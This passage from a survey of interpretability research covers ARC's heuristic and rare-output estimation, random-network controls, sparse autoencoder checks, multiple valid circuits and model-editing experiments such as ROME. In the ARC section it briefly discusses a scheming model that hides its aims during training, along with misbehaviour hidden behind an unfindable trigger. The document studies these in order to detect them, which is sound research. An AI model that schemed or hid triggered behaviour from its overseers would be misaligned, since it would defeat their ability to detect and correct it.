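They had no such remedy for errors without structure. An explanation of a network's weights is never quite exact, and the remainder looks like noise. Suppose 100 small errors each move a score up or down by 1. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 10. But without a reason for them to cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified several weight tables separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost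 nothing.

They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem could get worse in deeper networks, where errors pass through many layers, and even an excellent explanation might not lead to a useful proof. They suggest analyzing what typically happens instead of the worst case, which means giving up proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has been working on possible replacements for proof.

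### Estimates that a new argument can change

ARC's approach starts from the presumption of independence. Christiano and colleagues base their heuristic estimates on this rule, treating quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. The following example adapts one of their small logical circuits to hiring, and its estimate needs more than one revision to be correct.

A tool reads three facts about an applicant: whether she has sales experience, a degree and a reference. Each is true of half the applicants, independently of the others. The tool has two internal units:

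- Unit 1 is on if she has exactly one of sales experience and a reference, and also has at least one of sales experience and a degree.
- Unit 2 is on if she has exactly one of sales experience and a reference, and also has at least one of a degree and a reference.

The tool sends her application to a human reader if exactly one of the units is on. The engineer wants to estimate how often this happens without running the tool.

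The probability that exactly one of two facts is true is 1/2, and the probability that at least one of two facts is true is 3/4. The engineer assumes that these conditions are independent and multiplies their probabilities, so each unit is on with probability 3/8. She also assumes that the units are independent of each other, so the probability that exactly one is on is 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%.

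A colleague points out that neither unit can be on unless the applicant has exactly one of sales experience and a reference. The engineer accepts this argument and considers only the half of applicants who meet this condition. Each unit is on for 3/4 of them. She knows of no further connection between the units, so she treats them as independent within this group and estimates the probability that exactly one is on as 2 × 3/4 × 1/4, or 3/8. Multiplying by the 1/2 for the shared condition gives 3/16, or about 19%, across all applicants.

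Someone else then points out that an applicant who meets the shared condition always turns on at least one unit. If she has sales experience, unit 1 is on, and if she has a reference, unit 2 is on. The other unit depends only on whether she has a degree. So exactly one unit is on when she meets the shared condition and has no degree, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. Checking all eight combinations confirms that this is the true value.

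The engineer could not tell from the first calculation that 47% was nearly twice the right answer. With a large network, she couldn't check the answer by going through all the combinations, so she would never know for certain that her latest revision was the last.

A valid argument can move an estimate further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues imagine three unknown numbers, each either +1 or −1. With no other information, the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that the first number is +1 raises the guess to 1. If the other two are −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. This can happen by chance, but they also warn that anyone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find some. An auditor should therefore be careful with an estimate that relies only on arguments chosen by the company that sells the tool.

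ARC wants a formal procedure that takes a question and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have, such as giving consistent estimates for a sum and its parts, respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments. In 2022 they knew of no procedure with all six, and their own best attempt sometimes produced probabilities below 0 or above 1. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that the procedure should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if it can predict that its estimates will be 2 points too low on average, it should already have raised them.

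Christiano and colleagues prefer this kind of reasoning to sampling partly because they think it reveals something about why a probability has the value it does, although they admit they can't make that distinction precise. The example gives their view some support. A thousand runs of the tool would show that it sends about 25% of applications to a human reader, but the arguments also show that it doesn't send an application if the applicant has a degree.

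### Estimating rare outputs

The case for estimating probabilities from a network's structure looks strongest when an event is too rare to sample. If n tests produce no failures, we can only bound the failure rate at about 3/n, which doesn't help much with a failure that occurs once in 100 million uses. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether other methods could do better than sampling.

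They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random text, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. For each combination, they picked 256 target words or pieces of words that the model produced as its next output with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs per target, so few that ordinary sampling would nearly always have produced no instances of the target.

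Two of their methods use importance sampling, which means sampling inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output, then correcting the estimate for that change. Suppose the rating tool insults 1 applicant in 100 million. The engineer finds that it insults 1% of applicants whose applications contain a certain word, which appears in 1 application in a million. She generates applications, half of which contain the word, making it 500,000 times as common. The tool insults the applicant in 0.5% of them, and dividing by 500,000 gives the original rate of 1 in 100 million. A thousand runs are enough to see about five insults.

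Her answer is a frequency on a stated distribution, as in ordinary sampling. Its weakness is that she first has to find inputs that cause the insult. If there is a second trigger she hasn't found, her estimate will probably be too low.

The other two methods don't need to find any such input. The more successful one records the model's final activations on random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 recorded activations into more than 4 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. The estimate fails if the parts are not independent, which is possible because uncorrelated quantities can still be related. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the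 square.

Both versions of importance sampling beat this method, which beat simply fitting a bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every target. The version of importance sampling that alters each position in the text separately did best on the smaller models, and the version that accounts for how words act together did best on the larger ones.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

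p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero when the estimate is exactly right. An estimate ten times too low scores about 6.7 and one ten times too high about 1.4, so the formula treats a missed danger as worse than a false alarm. That would suit a company deciding whether a model is safe to release, but someone with a limited budget for investigating alarms might weigh the errors differently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about matching the score to the costs of each error, and proposes a new family of scores for the purpose. It also criticises both kinds of method. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and gives an estimate of zero, while the presumption of independence tends to make estimates too high.

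The method based on structure did worse in this experiment. Wu and Hilton still think such methods are worth developing, because in some cases searching for a trigger is infeasible. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 apparently random bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular output, but anyone can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the bits as random. If a model misbehaved only when its scrambled input matched a particular value, no practical search would find the trigger.

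The experiment also differed greatly from the failures that worry people most. Wu and Hilton drew each word independently, which doesn't produce realistic text, and looked only for a single output word. They note that a developer could filter out one forbidden word, whereas real harm is more likely to come from long outputs or a series of actions.

### ARC's programme since 2024

ARC has since moved to simpler networks and a more definite goal. According to a summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, the researchers now work from the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's structure should be able to do at least as well. Unlike the search for an ideal reasoning procedure, this gives the programme a test that it can clearly fail.

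It passed the test on wide networks with random weights, where its estimates beat sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this result to part of the first step in a proof by induction, where one proves a simple case and then shows how to get from each case to the next. By that analogy, the researchers still have to extend the result from untrained networks to trained ones, which are the ones that matter to our engineer and auditor. The center has also developed methods for some other estimation problems and launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director calls the plan to find explanations and use them to detect misaligned models "an ambitious bet".

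Even if the bet succeeds, the result may not be an explanation in the usual sense. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* warns that the explanations could be as large as the network and just as hard for people to understand. Another program would take them as input and produce the estimate. The recruiter couldn't use such an explanation, because it would be no simpler than the network. The auditor might still find the estimate useful if she had good reason to trust the program, but she would be relying on its output much as the recruiter relies on the model's.

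Smaller explanations raise a different problem, because they have to leave something out. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* considers a model that is scheming, meaning it secretly pursues its own aims while behaving well in training. The scheming contributes nothing to the model's measured performance, so a limited explanation built to account for that performance could easily omit it. The explanation would have to include the scheming while leaving out many other details that don't affect performance either. In a later comment there, someone who had returned to ARC claims that the researchers have much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

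## Tests of how well current explanations fit networks

The proofs and estimates in the previous section worked on small or untrained networks. For the language models people use, researchers usually propose an explanation and score how well it predicts the network's activations or outputs. A high score can be misleading, because the same method may score nearly as well on a network that has learned nothing, and a different explanation may score just as well on the same network.

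### Random networks as a control

Researchers can test an interpretability method by applying it to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018 with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter most to an image classifier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that the maps can still look plausible after researchers randomise the classifier's weights. If a map looks much the same for a trained classifier and a randomised one, it is poor evidence of what the trained classifier learned.

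*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each layer's activations over the sentence. They looked for components of these averages that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some passed the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance, even though the network with random weights had learned nothing.

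These correlations are the same kind of error as the salmon's emotions. If 500 irrelevant components are tested at a 5% cut-off, about 25 should pass by luck. The standard correction makes the cut-off stricter as the number of tests grows, for instance by dividing it by that number, and correlations this weak are unlikely to pass the stricter cut-off.

The correction doesn't help with probes. A probe on the same random network predicted sentiment better than chance, even on sentences outside its training set. This is probably because a random network starts from the same random list of numbers every time a given word appears. The activations still depend on which words are in the sentence, so a probe can learn that the numbers for "dreadful" go with bad reviews. The probe's success comes from how words are used in film reviews, so it isn't evidence about what BERT learned.

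So the probe needs a tougher comparison than guessing. Researchers can train the same kind of probe on many randomised copies of the network and count how many copies do at least as well as the real one. If m out of B copies do, the p-value is

(1 + m)/(B + 1).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, just under 1%. Twenty copies are enough to get below 5%, so the check is practical for many methods.

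With 1,000 reviews and 100 randomised copies of BERT, probes on every layer of the real model did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the copies. The later layers had a larger lead over the copies, so a larger experiment might find a difference. Probes for parts of speech did better on the real model than on the copies only in the middle layers.

Another experiment tested whether the activations for place names in Pythia-160m, a small language model, contain latitude and longitude. This time the researchers kept the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it has learned for individual words, and randomised only the layers that process them. A probe accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates using the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the random layers. The probe did better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and the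 difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. The model seems to build up some representation of space, but much of what the probe detects is already in the embeddings.

What to randomise therefore depends on the question. Suppose the engineer can predict an applicant's sex from the activations at layer 10 and wants to know whether the layers up to that point helped produce this information. She should leave the embeddings unchanged in her randomised copies, because the input includes the applicant's name, whose embedding may already reveal the applicant's sex.

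### Readable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to ones trained on randomised versions of the same models. One version was the model before training. In others, the researchers replaced the numbers in each weight table with random ones that had the same average and spread.

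To score each feature, a language model read texts on which the feature was strong and wrote a description of it. It was then given texts with some words marked, and used the description to judge whether the marks were in the right places. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. On the smallest models, the trained version scored more clearly above the randomised one.

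One kind of randomness did bring the scores close to chance. Heap and colleagues gave a word fresh random numbers every time it appeared, so nothing consistent about the word was left. This result fits the explanation of the BERT result above, and one of their own suggestions is that random networks largely preserve structure already in the text.

The scores also did not reflect how closely features were tied to particular words. In the randomised models, features tended to respond to one word or a handful of words at every layer, while in the trained models they became less tied to particular words in the later layers. A feature that responds only to "Susan" is easy to describe and will score very well, but it is no evidence that the network has a concept of female names. Joshi and colleagues rightly conclude that a good description predicts when a feature is active but does not establish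 that the feature affects the output.

### How much sparse autoencoders recover

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so we can't check directly what share of them an autoencoder finds. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead made artificial activations from a known list of features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added together about 20 at a time, with varying strengths. Then they trained sparse autoencoders of four designs on these activations.

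The usual score for an autoencoder is its explained variance:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction)/(variance of the activations).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no better than always guessing the average scores 0.

When all the directions were equally common, three of the designs scored about 0.67 but found almost none of the directions; one found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. The researchers then made some directions far more common than others, which is closer to what people see in real networks. All four designs scored about 0.71, but TopK found only 43% of the directions and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

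Missing the rare features barely affects an average score, but the auditor may care about exactly the rare applications in which they matter.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones on a real model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. Under the mildest restriction, each feature's direction started at random and could move only a limited distance during training. Explained variance fell surprisingly little, from 0.85 to 0.79, as did the interpretability score, from 0.90 to 0.87. On a test of editing facts, such as changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping French as its language, the restricted version scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72.

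Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match full training, but this is fair only for the mildly restricted one, which leaves a good deal of room for learning. Its directions may turn by up to about 37 degrees from their starting points, and a space with over 2,000 dimensions contains a great many directions within that range. When the directions stayed completely random, explained variance dropped to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Only one test's score barely changed. At one setting, the best single feature identified concepts such as sentiment with 70% accuracy whether the directions were random or not. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance. The researchers present their work as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders, and the results support that reading.

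Researchers also measure coverage by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and recording how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next word. They usually compare this with the effect of replacing the activations with zeros. Suppose a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, is normally 3.0 but rises to 3.2 with the reconstruction and to 11 with zeros. The reconstruction causes 0.2/8, or 2.5%, of the increase that zeros cause, so researchers can say that it recovers 97.5% of the loss.

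That sounds excellent partly because zeros damage the predictions so much. For anyone who needs the missing detail, the rise of 0.2 also matters, as does how it compares with the difference between this model and a weaker one. Heap and colleagues point out that randomised networks are not a useful control here, because they predict badly with or without the reconstruction.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

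A control can show that a method's findings depend on training, but not that the explanation is the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether more than one explanation fits, using networks so small that they could try a very large number of explanations for each. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

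They first looked for circuits by running each possible subnetwork on its own, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for interpretations of its neurons as logical operations, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry it out. Several algorithms can compute XOR. For example, a network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check separately for the first input without the second and the second without the first.

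The researchers tested each match with a version of activation patching. Suppose certain neurons represent the answer to "is at least one input true?" If we copy in their activations from a run where the answer was different, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's output would. A match is perfect if every swap has the predicted result. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

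When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had only one circuit with only one interpretation. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either.

Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which do a huge number of things with the same weights. But language models are also much larger, and nobody has shown whether the effect of size or of the number of functions is stronger. The largest network in the study distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that the networks they studied are far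 from a modern language model, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

The counts matter more for some purposes than for others. Two explanations are incompatible by the study's definition if they give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. The location matters to the engineer, who has to choose what to edit, but not to the recruiter.

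### Mapping a network to any algorithm

Matching an algorithm to a network requires a rule for translating activations into the algorithm's variables, called an alignment map. Most researchers use linear maps because they assume that a network stores each piece of information along a direction in its activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Without limits on the map, a successful match is therefore not evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

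Roughly, this is because the activations often still contain everything about the input, so a complicated enough map can compute any variable from them, whether or not the network ever does. Suppose the model's ratings so far fit both "it marks down women" and "it marks down unfamiliar names". With an unrestricted map, the engineer could locate either rule inside the network, because the map itself would compute the rule.

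If a researcher allows only linear maps, a match is harder to get and therefore more informative. But her conclusion then depends on the assumption that the network stores information linearly, and if it doesn't, she may miss a mechanism that is there. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated the map may be without some such assumption. Anyone who reports a match should therefore say what kind of map it needed.

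### Too little evidence or too many causes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit equally well. One is underspecification, which means that the evidence is too limited to choose between them. The engineer has this problem when all the women's names in her test set are rare. Underspecification mainly affects methods that look for patterns without intervening, such as probes, attribution scores and sparse autoencoders.

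Overdetermination means that the network itself contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour, like the two attention heads that can each lower a woman's rating. It mainly affects methods that intervene on the network, such as ablation and the search for circuits.

Researchers can address underspecification by restricting the explanations they allow, for instance by using only very simple probes, but they need more targeted interventions to address overdetermination. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, that nobody can tell apart without a magnet.

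Removing questions from a test never narrows the choice of explanations, because every explanation that passes the full list also passes the shorter one, and others may pass too. If several explanations remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. An engineer who had only switched off parts of the network would then report that either head is sufficient, not that she had found the head responsible.

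### Testing six published circuits

In practice, researchers usually publish one circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six from the research literature. Two are in networks that researchers built by hand to contain a known circuit. The other four are circuits that people discovered in trained networks:

- The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the next piece of text should be "ley".
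- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the description of a piece of computer code.
- The indirect-object circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

The last two are in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and the other trained networks are smaller.

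Each test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that researchers keep unless the data count strongly enough against it. The equivalence test assumes that the circuit does the task about as well as the whole network, in the sense that

|P(the circuit scores higher than the network) − ½| < 0.1.

The independence test examines what remains of the network after researchers remove the circuit. Its null hypothesis is that the remainder's performance is statistically independent of the whole network's, as we would expect if the circuit contained everything relevant. The minimality test looks for connections that the circuit doesn't need. Researchers add random connections to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one. The null hypothesis is that removing one of the circuit's own connections has a bigger effect than removing a random one in more than 90% of cases.

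| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These null hypotheses all assume that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes unless the data show a fault. With little enough data, almost any circuit would pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests overlook a bad circuit, so the passes are weaker evidence than the failures.

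The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better than the network and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that does 1% worse on every input fails just as one that does 50% worse would. We can conclude from these failures that the discovered circuits leave something out, but not that they leave out much.

Some circuits also include connections that contribute little. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on how well each imitated the network.

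The circuits do much better when compared with random circuits. The null hypothesis here is that the circuit imitates the network better than a random circuit does less than 90% of the time, so rejecting it favors the circuit. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits beat random circuits that were 90% of the size of the whole network, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random ones that were 30% of its size. People who find circuits are therefore finding something real, even if "the circuit for indirect objects" is too strong a name for it.

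The damage from removing a circuit was a less reliable guide to its importance. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more harm than removing an equally large random circuit from the rest of the network. But for the two GPT-2 circuits, removing the circuit also did more harm than removing everything, which should not happen if damage measures importance. This happened when the researchers replaced activations with those from a similar sentence, but not when they replaced them with zeros.

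### When an error rate means something

That anomaly is one example of results depending on choices that have little to do with the network. Shi and colleagues report more generally that circuits are not robust to changes in the experimental setup. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose that found different features in sparse autoencoders from separate training runs on the same data. Joshi and colleagues point to circuits that work on the test inputs but are brittle on others.

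The engineer can measure some of this instability herself. Suppose she draws 20 random samples from her applications and searches for a circuit in each. One attention head appears in 19 of the 20 circuits and another in only 8. She has good reason to distrust any explanation that depends on the second head. Including the first head may still be a mistake, because a method can return the same wrong answer every time, so she also needs a control.

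To interpret how often a circuit disagrees with the full model, we need to know how often random circuits of the same size do. Suppose a company reports that its circuit and the full model disagree about who gets an interview in only 5% of cases. If random circuits disagree with the model in 40% of cases, the company's circuit matches the model much better than they do. But if most applicants are so far below the cut-off that random circuits disagree in only 7% of cases, the company's circuit improves on them by just 2 percentage points.

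When repeated searches produce different circuits, the engineer should be less confident in any one of them, even if it predicts well. Suppose the searches produce ten incompatible circuits, each with an error rate of 5% on fresh applications. The 5% is a usable forecast of how often each circuit will mispredict an interview decision, but it doesn't justify 95% confidence in her circuit. If exactly one of the ten is the real mechanism and she has no reason to prefer any of them, her confidence in each should be 10%, well below the 50% she needed for even a reversible edit.

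### Several explanations for one purpose

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues consider this reply and note that someone with a practical aim may only need an explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. They also mention that Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Engineers can use whichever is more convenient.

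A similar argument arose over a method that searches for the direction in a network's activations that carries a particular variable. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that changing activations along such a direction can switch on a normally dormant pathway. The change then affects the output, but the explanation misdescribes how the network usually works. Wu and colleagues defended the method in 2024, replying in part that its explanations still allow prediction and control. Both sides can be right, because an explanation can be useful for prediction and control without describing how the network usually works.

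The analogy with physics is limited, because the two formulations of mechanics agree about every experiment, while explanations of a network may agree on the inputs and interventions that researchers have tried and disagree on others. The engineer needs to know whether the explanations disagree about anything that affects her decision. If all ten circuits imply that disabling a certain head will close the gap between men's and women's ratings, she can try the edit without knowing which circuit is right. If only six imply it, disabling the head is a useful experiment, because the result will count against either those six or the other four.

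## Experiments on editing models

An engineer who wants to change a model can test her explanation by making the change and checking the results. Suppose the hiring model marks down graduates of one college because it wrongly treats the college as unaccredited, and the engineer thinks she knows where the network stores this mistake. Her edit should make the model treat the college as accredited. It should also work in related cases, such as applications that use the college's old name or mention its nursing school. And it should not have side effects, such as raising the ratings of graduates from colleges that really are unaccredited. An explanation can correctly predict one of these results without predicting the others.

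Most experiments on editing use simple facts, because researchers can easily check whether a model's answer has changed.

### How causal tracing locates a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a language model stores facts such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

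1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers record its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and "Seattle" becomes much less probable.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at one position in the text and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that activation carries information the model needs.

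They measure the effect of an activation as

P(Seattle, with noise and the activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise).

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

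They then restored early activations while holding the MLPs at that position in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers now had no effect, which suggests that the information has to pass through the MLPs. Holding attention in its corrupted state instead did not cause a similar loss of effect.

Meng and colleagues concluded that when the model reaches the end of a subject's name, MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored information about the subject and add it to the residual stream. Attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer.

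### From the explanation to an edit

This explanation suggested a way to change a fact. The last step in an MLP multiplies a list of neuron activations k by a weight table W to produce the output v = Wk. Meng and colleagues treat k as a key that identifies the subject, and v as the information stored under that key. To change the Space Needle's location to Paris in the model, their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), requires the key for the Space Needle and a new value.

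The key k\* is the average of the neuron activations for "Space Needle" after 50 short random openings. To get the value v\*, the researchers search for an output that would make the model answer "Paris", while changing its predictions after "Space Needle is a" as little as possible. They then replace W with

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k\* / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The table C, which they estimate from Wikipedia text, describes how keys vary and occur together.

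For any key k, the edit changes the MLP's output by (v\* − Wk\*) multiplied by the number uᵀk. For the Space Needle this number is 1, so the output becomes exactly v\*. For a subject with a very different key it should be close to 0, so the output hardly changes. The explanation therefore predicts that the edit will change the model's answers to reworded questions about the Space Needle, since they contain the same name, but not its answers about where other landmarks are.

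To test this, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert into models. An edit passes the test of effect if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, and the test of reach if the same is true for reworded prompts. For similar subjects, the true answer should stay more probable than the new one. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any of them is low. These are the results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters:

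| Method | Effect | Rewordings | Similar subjects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning also changed the answer for similar subjects. Limited fine-tuning mostly avoided this but often failed on reworded prompts. ROME did well on both, so a partial explanation, covering only how the model recalls simple facts, led to a better edit than either baseline.

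The edit works in only one direction. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, a model may still output "the Space Needle" when prompted for the iconic landmark in Seattle, and changing that answer takes a second edit. Edited models also generate made-up details that fit the new fact. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated the claim that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

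### Whether the location mattered

Meng and colleagues used tracing results averaged over many facts to choose which layer to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) investigated whether tracing an individual fact also predicts where an edit to that fact will work. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew. ROME and its successor MEMIT edit within layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

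They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers, one at a time, and gave each edit a score of

(p_after − p_before)/(1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises this probability from 10% to 91% scores 0.9. If tracing shows where to edit, facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to change at layer 6. The correlation there was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

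Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in scores, and that adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures alone would be weak evidence, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they got similar results when they scored the edits on rewordings and similar subjects, and when they used other editing methods, another model and another set of facts. Across all the methods and tasks they tried, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model already knew, adding tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation than the choice of layer alone.

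One could conclude that the explanation was false. If "the model stores this fact at layer 17" means that layer 17 is the place to change the fact, the experiments are strong evidence against the claim.

Hase and colleagues prefer a different interpretation, in which tracing correctly shows where the model carries information about a fact. The engineer has a different question, which is where a change would alter the answer. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a large enough change at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. If layers 16 to 20 together add 5 points to the score for "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 that adds 20 points to "Paris" can change the answer without any edit to those later layers.

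One of their experiments gives this reading some support. They added noise to the subject, as in tracing, and edited the model to give the right answer anyway. Tracing predicted the success of these edits slightly better than in the other tasks, and the improvement was statistically clear. But it accounted for only about 3 points of variation, even though they designed the task to resemble tracing as closely as possible.

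The experiments support the broader explanation better than the claims about particular layers. As tracing suggested, editing the MLPs works better than editing attention, and editing at the end of the subject's name works better on average than editing elsewhere in the text. But the experiments undermine the common practice of treating a successful edit to a component as proof that the information is stored there. To test whether she has the right component, an engineer also needs to try the same edit on others. If those edits work just as well, the success of the first is little evidence of where the network stores the mistake.

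### Facts that should change and facts that should not

A change to one fact should change others that depend on it. If a footballer moves to a club in another country, his league changes too, but his mother doesn't. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, test such consequences in several ways. After adding a sibling for the musician Prince, for example, they check whether the model:

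- lists Prince as a sibling of the new person;
- can give the profession of Prince's new sibling;
- can name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince;
- gives the same answer about Prince Rogers Nelson, his full name;
- still lists his other siblings;
- still names the right mother.

The experiments count only edits that succeeded on the original question, and test only related facts that the model got right before the edit. A low score therefore can't be due to a failed edit or to facts the model already got wrong.

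Average accuracy for ROME and two other editing methods ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the type of fact. The edits nearly always carried over to other names for the subject. But when Cohen and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL with ROME, the model correctly answered only 27% of questions about direct logical consequences and about 38% of questions that combined the new fact with another. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that edited models perform even worse as a question requires more steps.

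The side effects were just as bad. GPT-2 XL still gave the right answer for only about 38% of the facts about the subject that should have stayed the same. CounterFact doesn't measure this problem because it tests whether *other* subjects change. The problem may arise because the key in ROME's formula depends mainly on the subject's name, so the edit inserts the new value whatever the question is about. The formula doesn't limit the change to the Space Needle's location, so protecting other facts, such as its height, depends on the search for v\*, which preserves only what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".

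Cohen and colleagues got better results when they left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this beat ROME by an average of 29 points. An engineer who can put a correction about the college into every prompt may therefore do better without any explanation of the network.

### Editing under realistic conditions

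Most evaluations before 2025 made editing look easier than it is. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that models had answered wrongly, used six methods to edit in the right answers, and asked again in the way users would. The edited Llama-2-7b-chat answered correctly 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% on standard tests.

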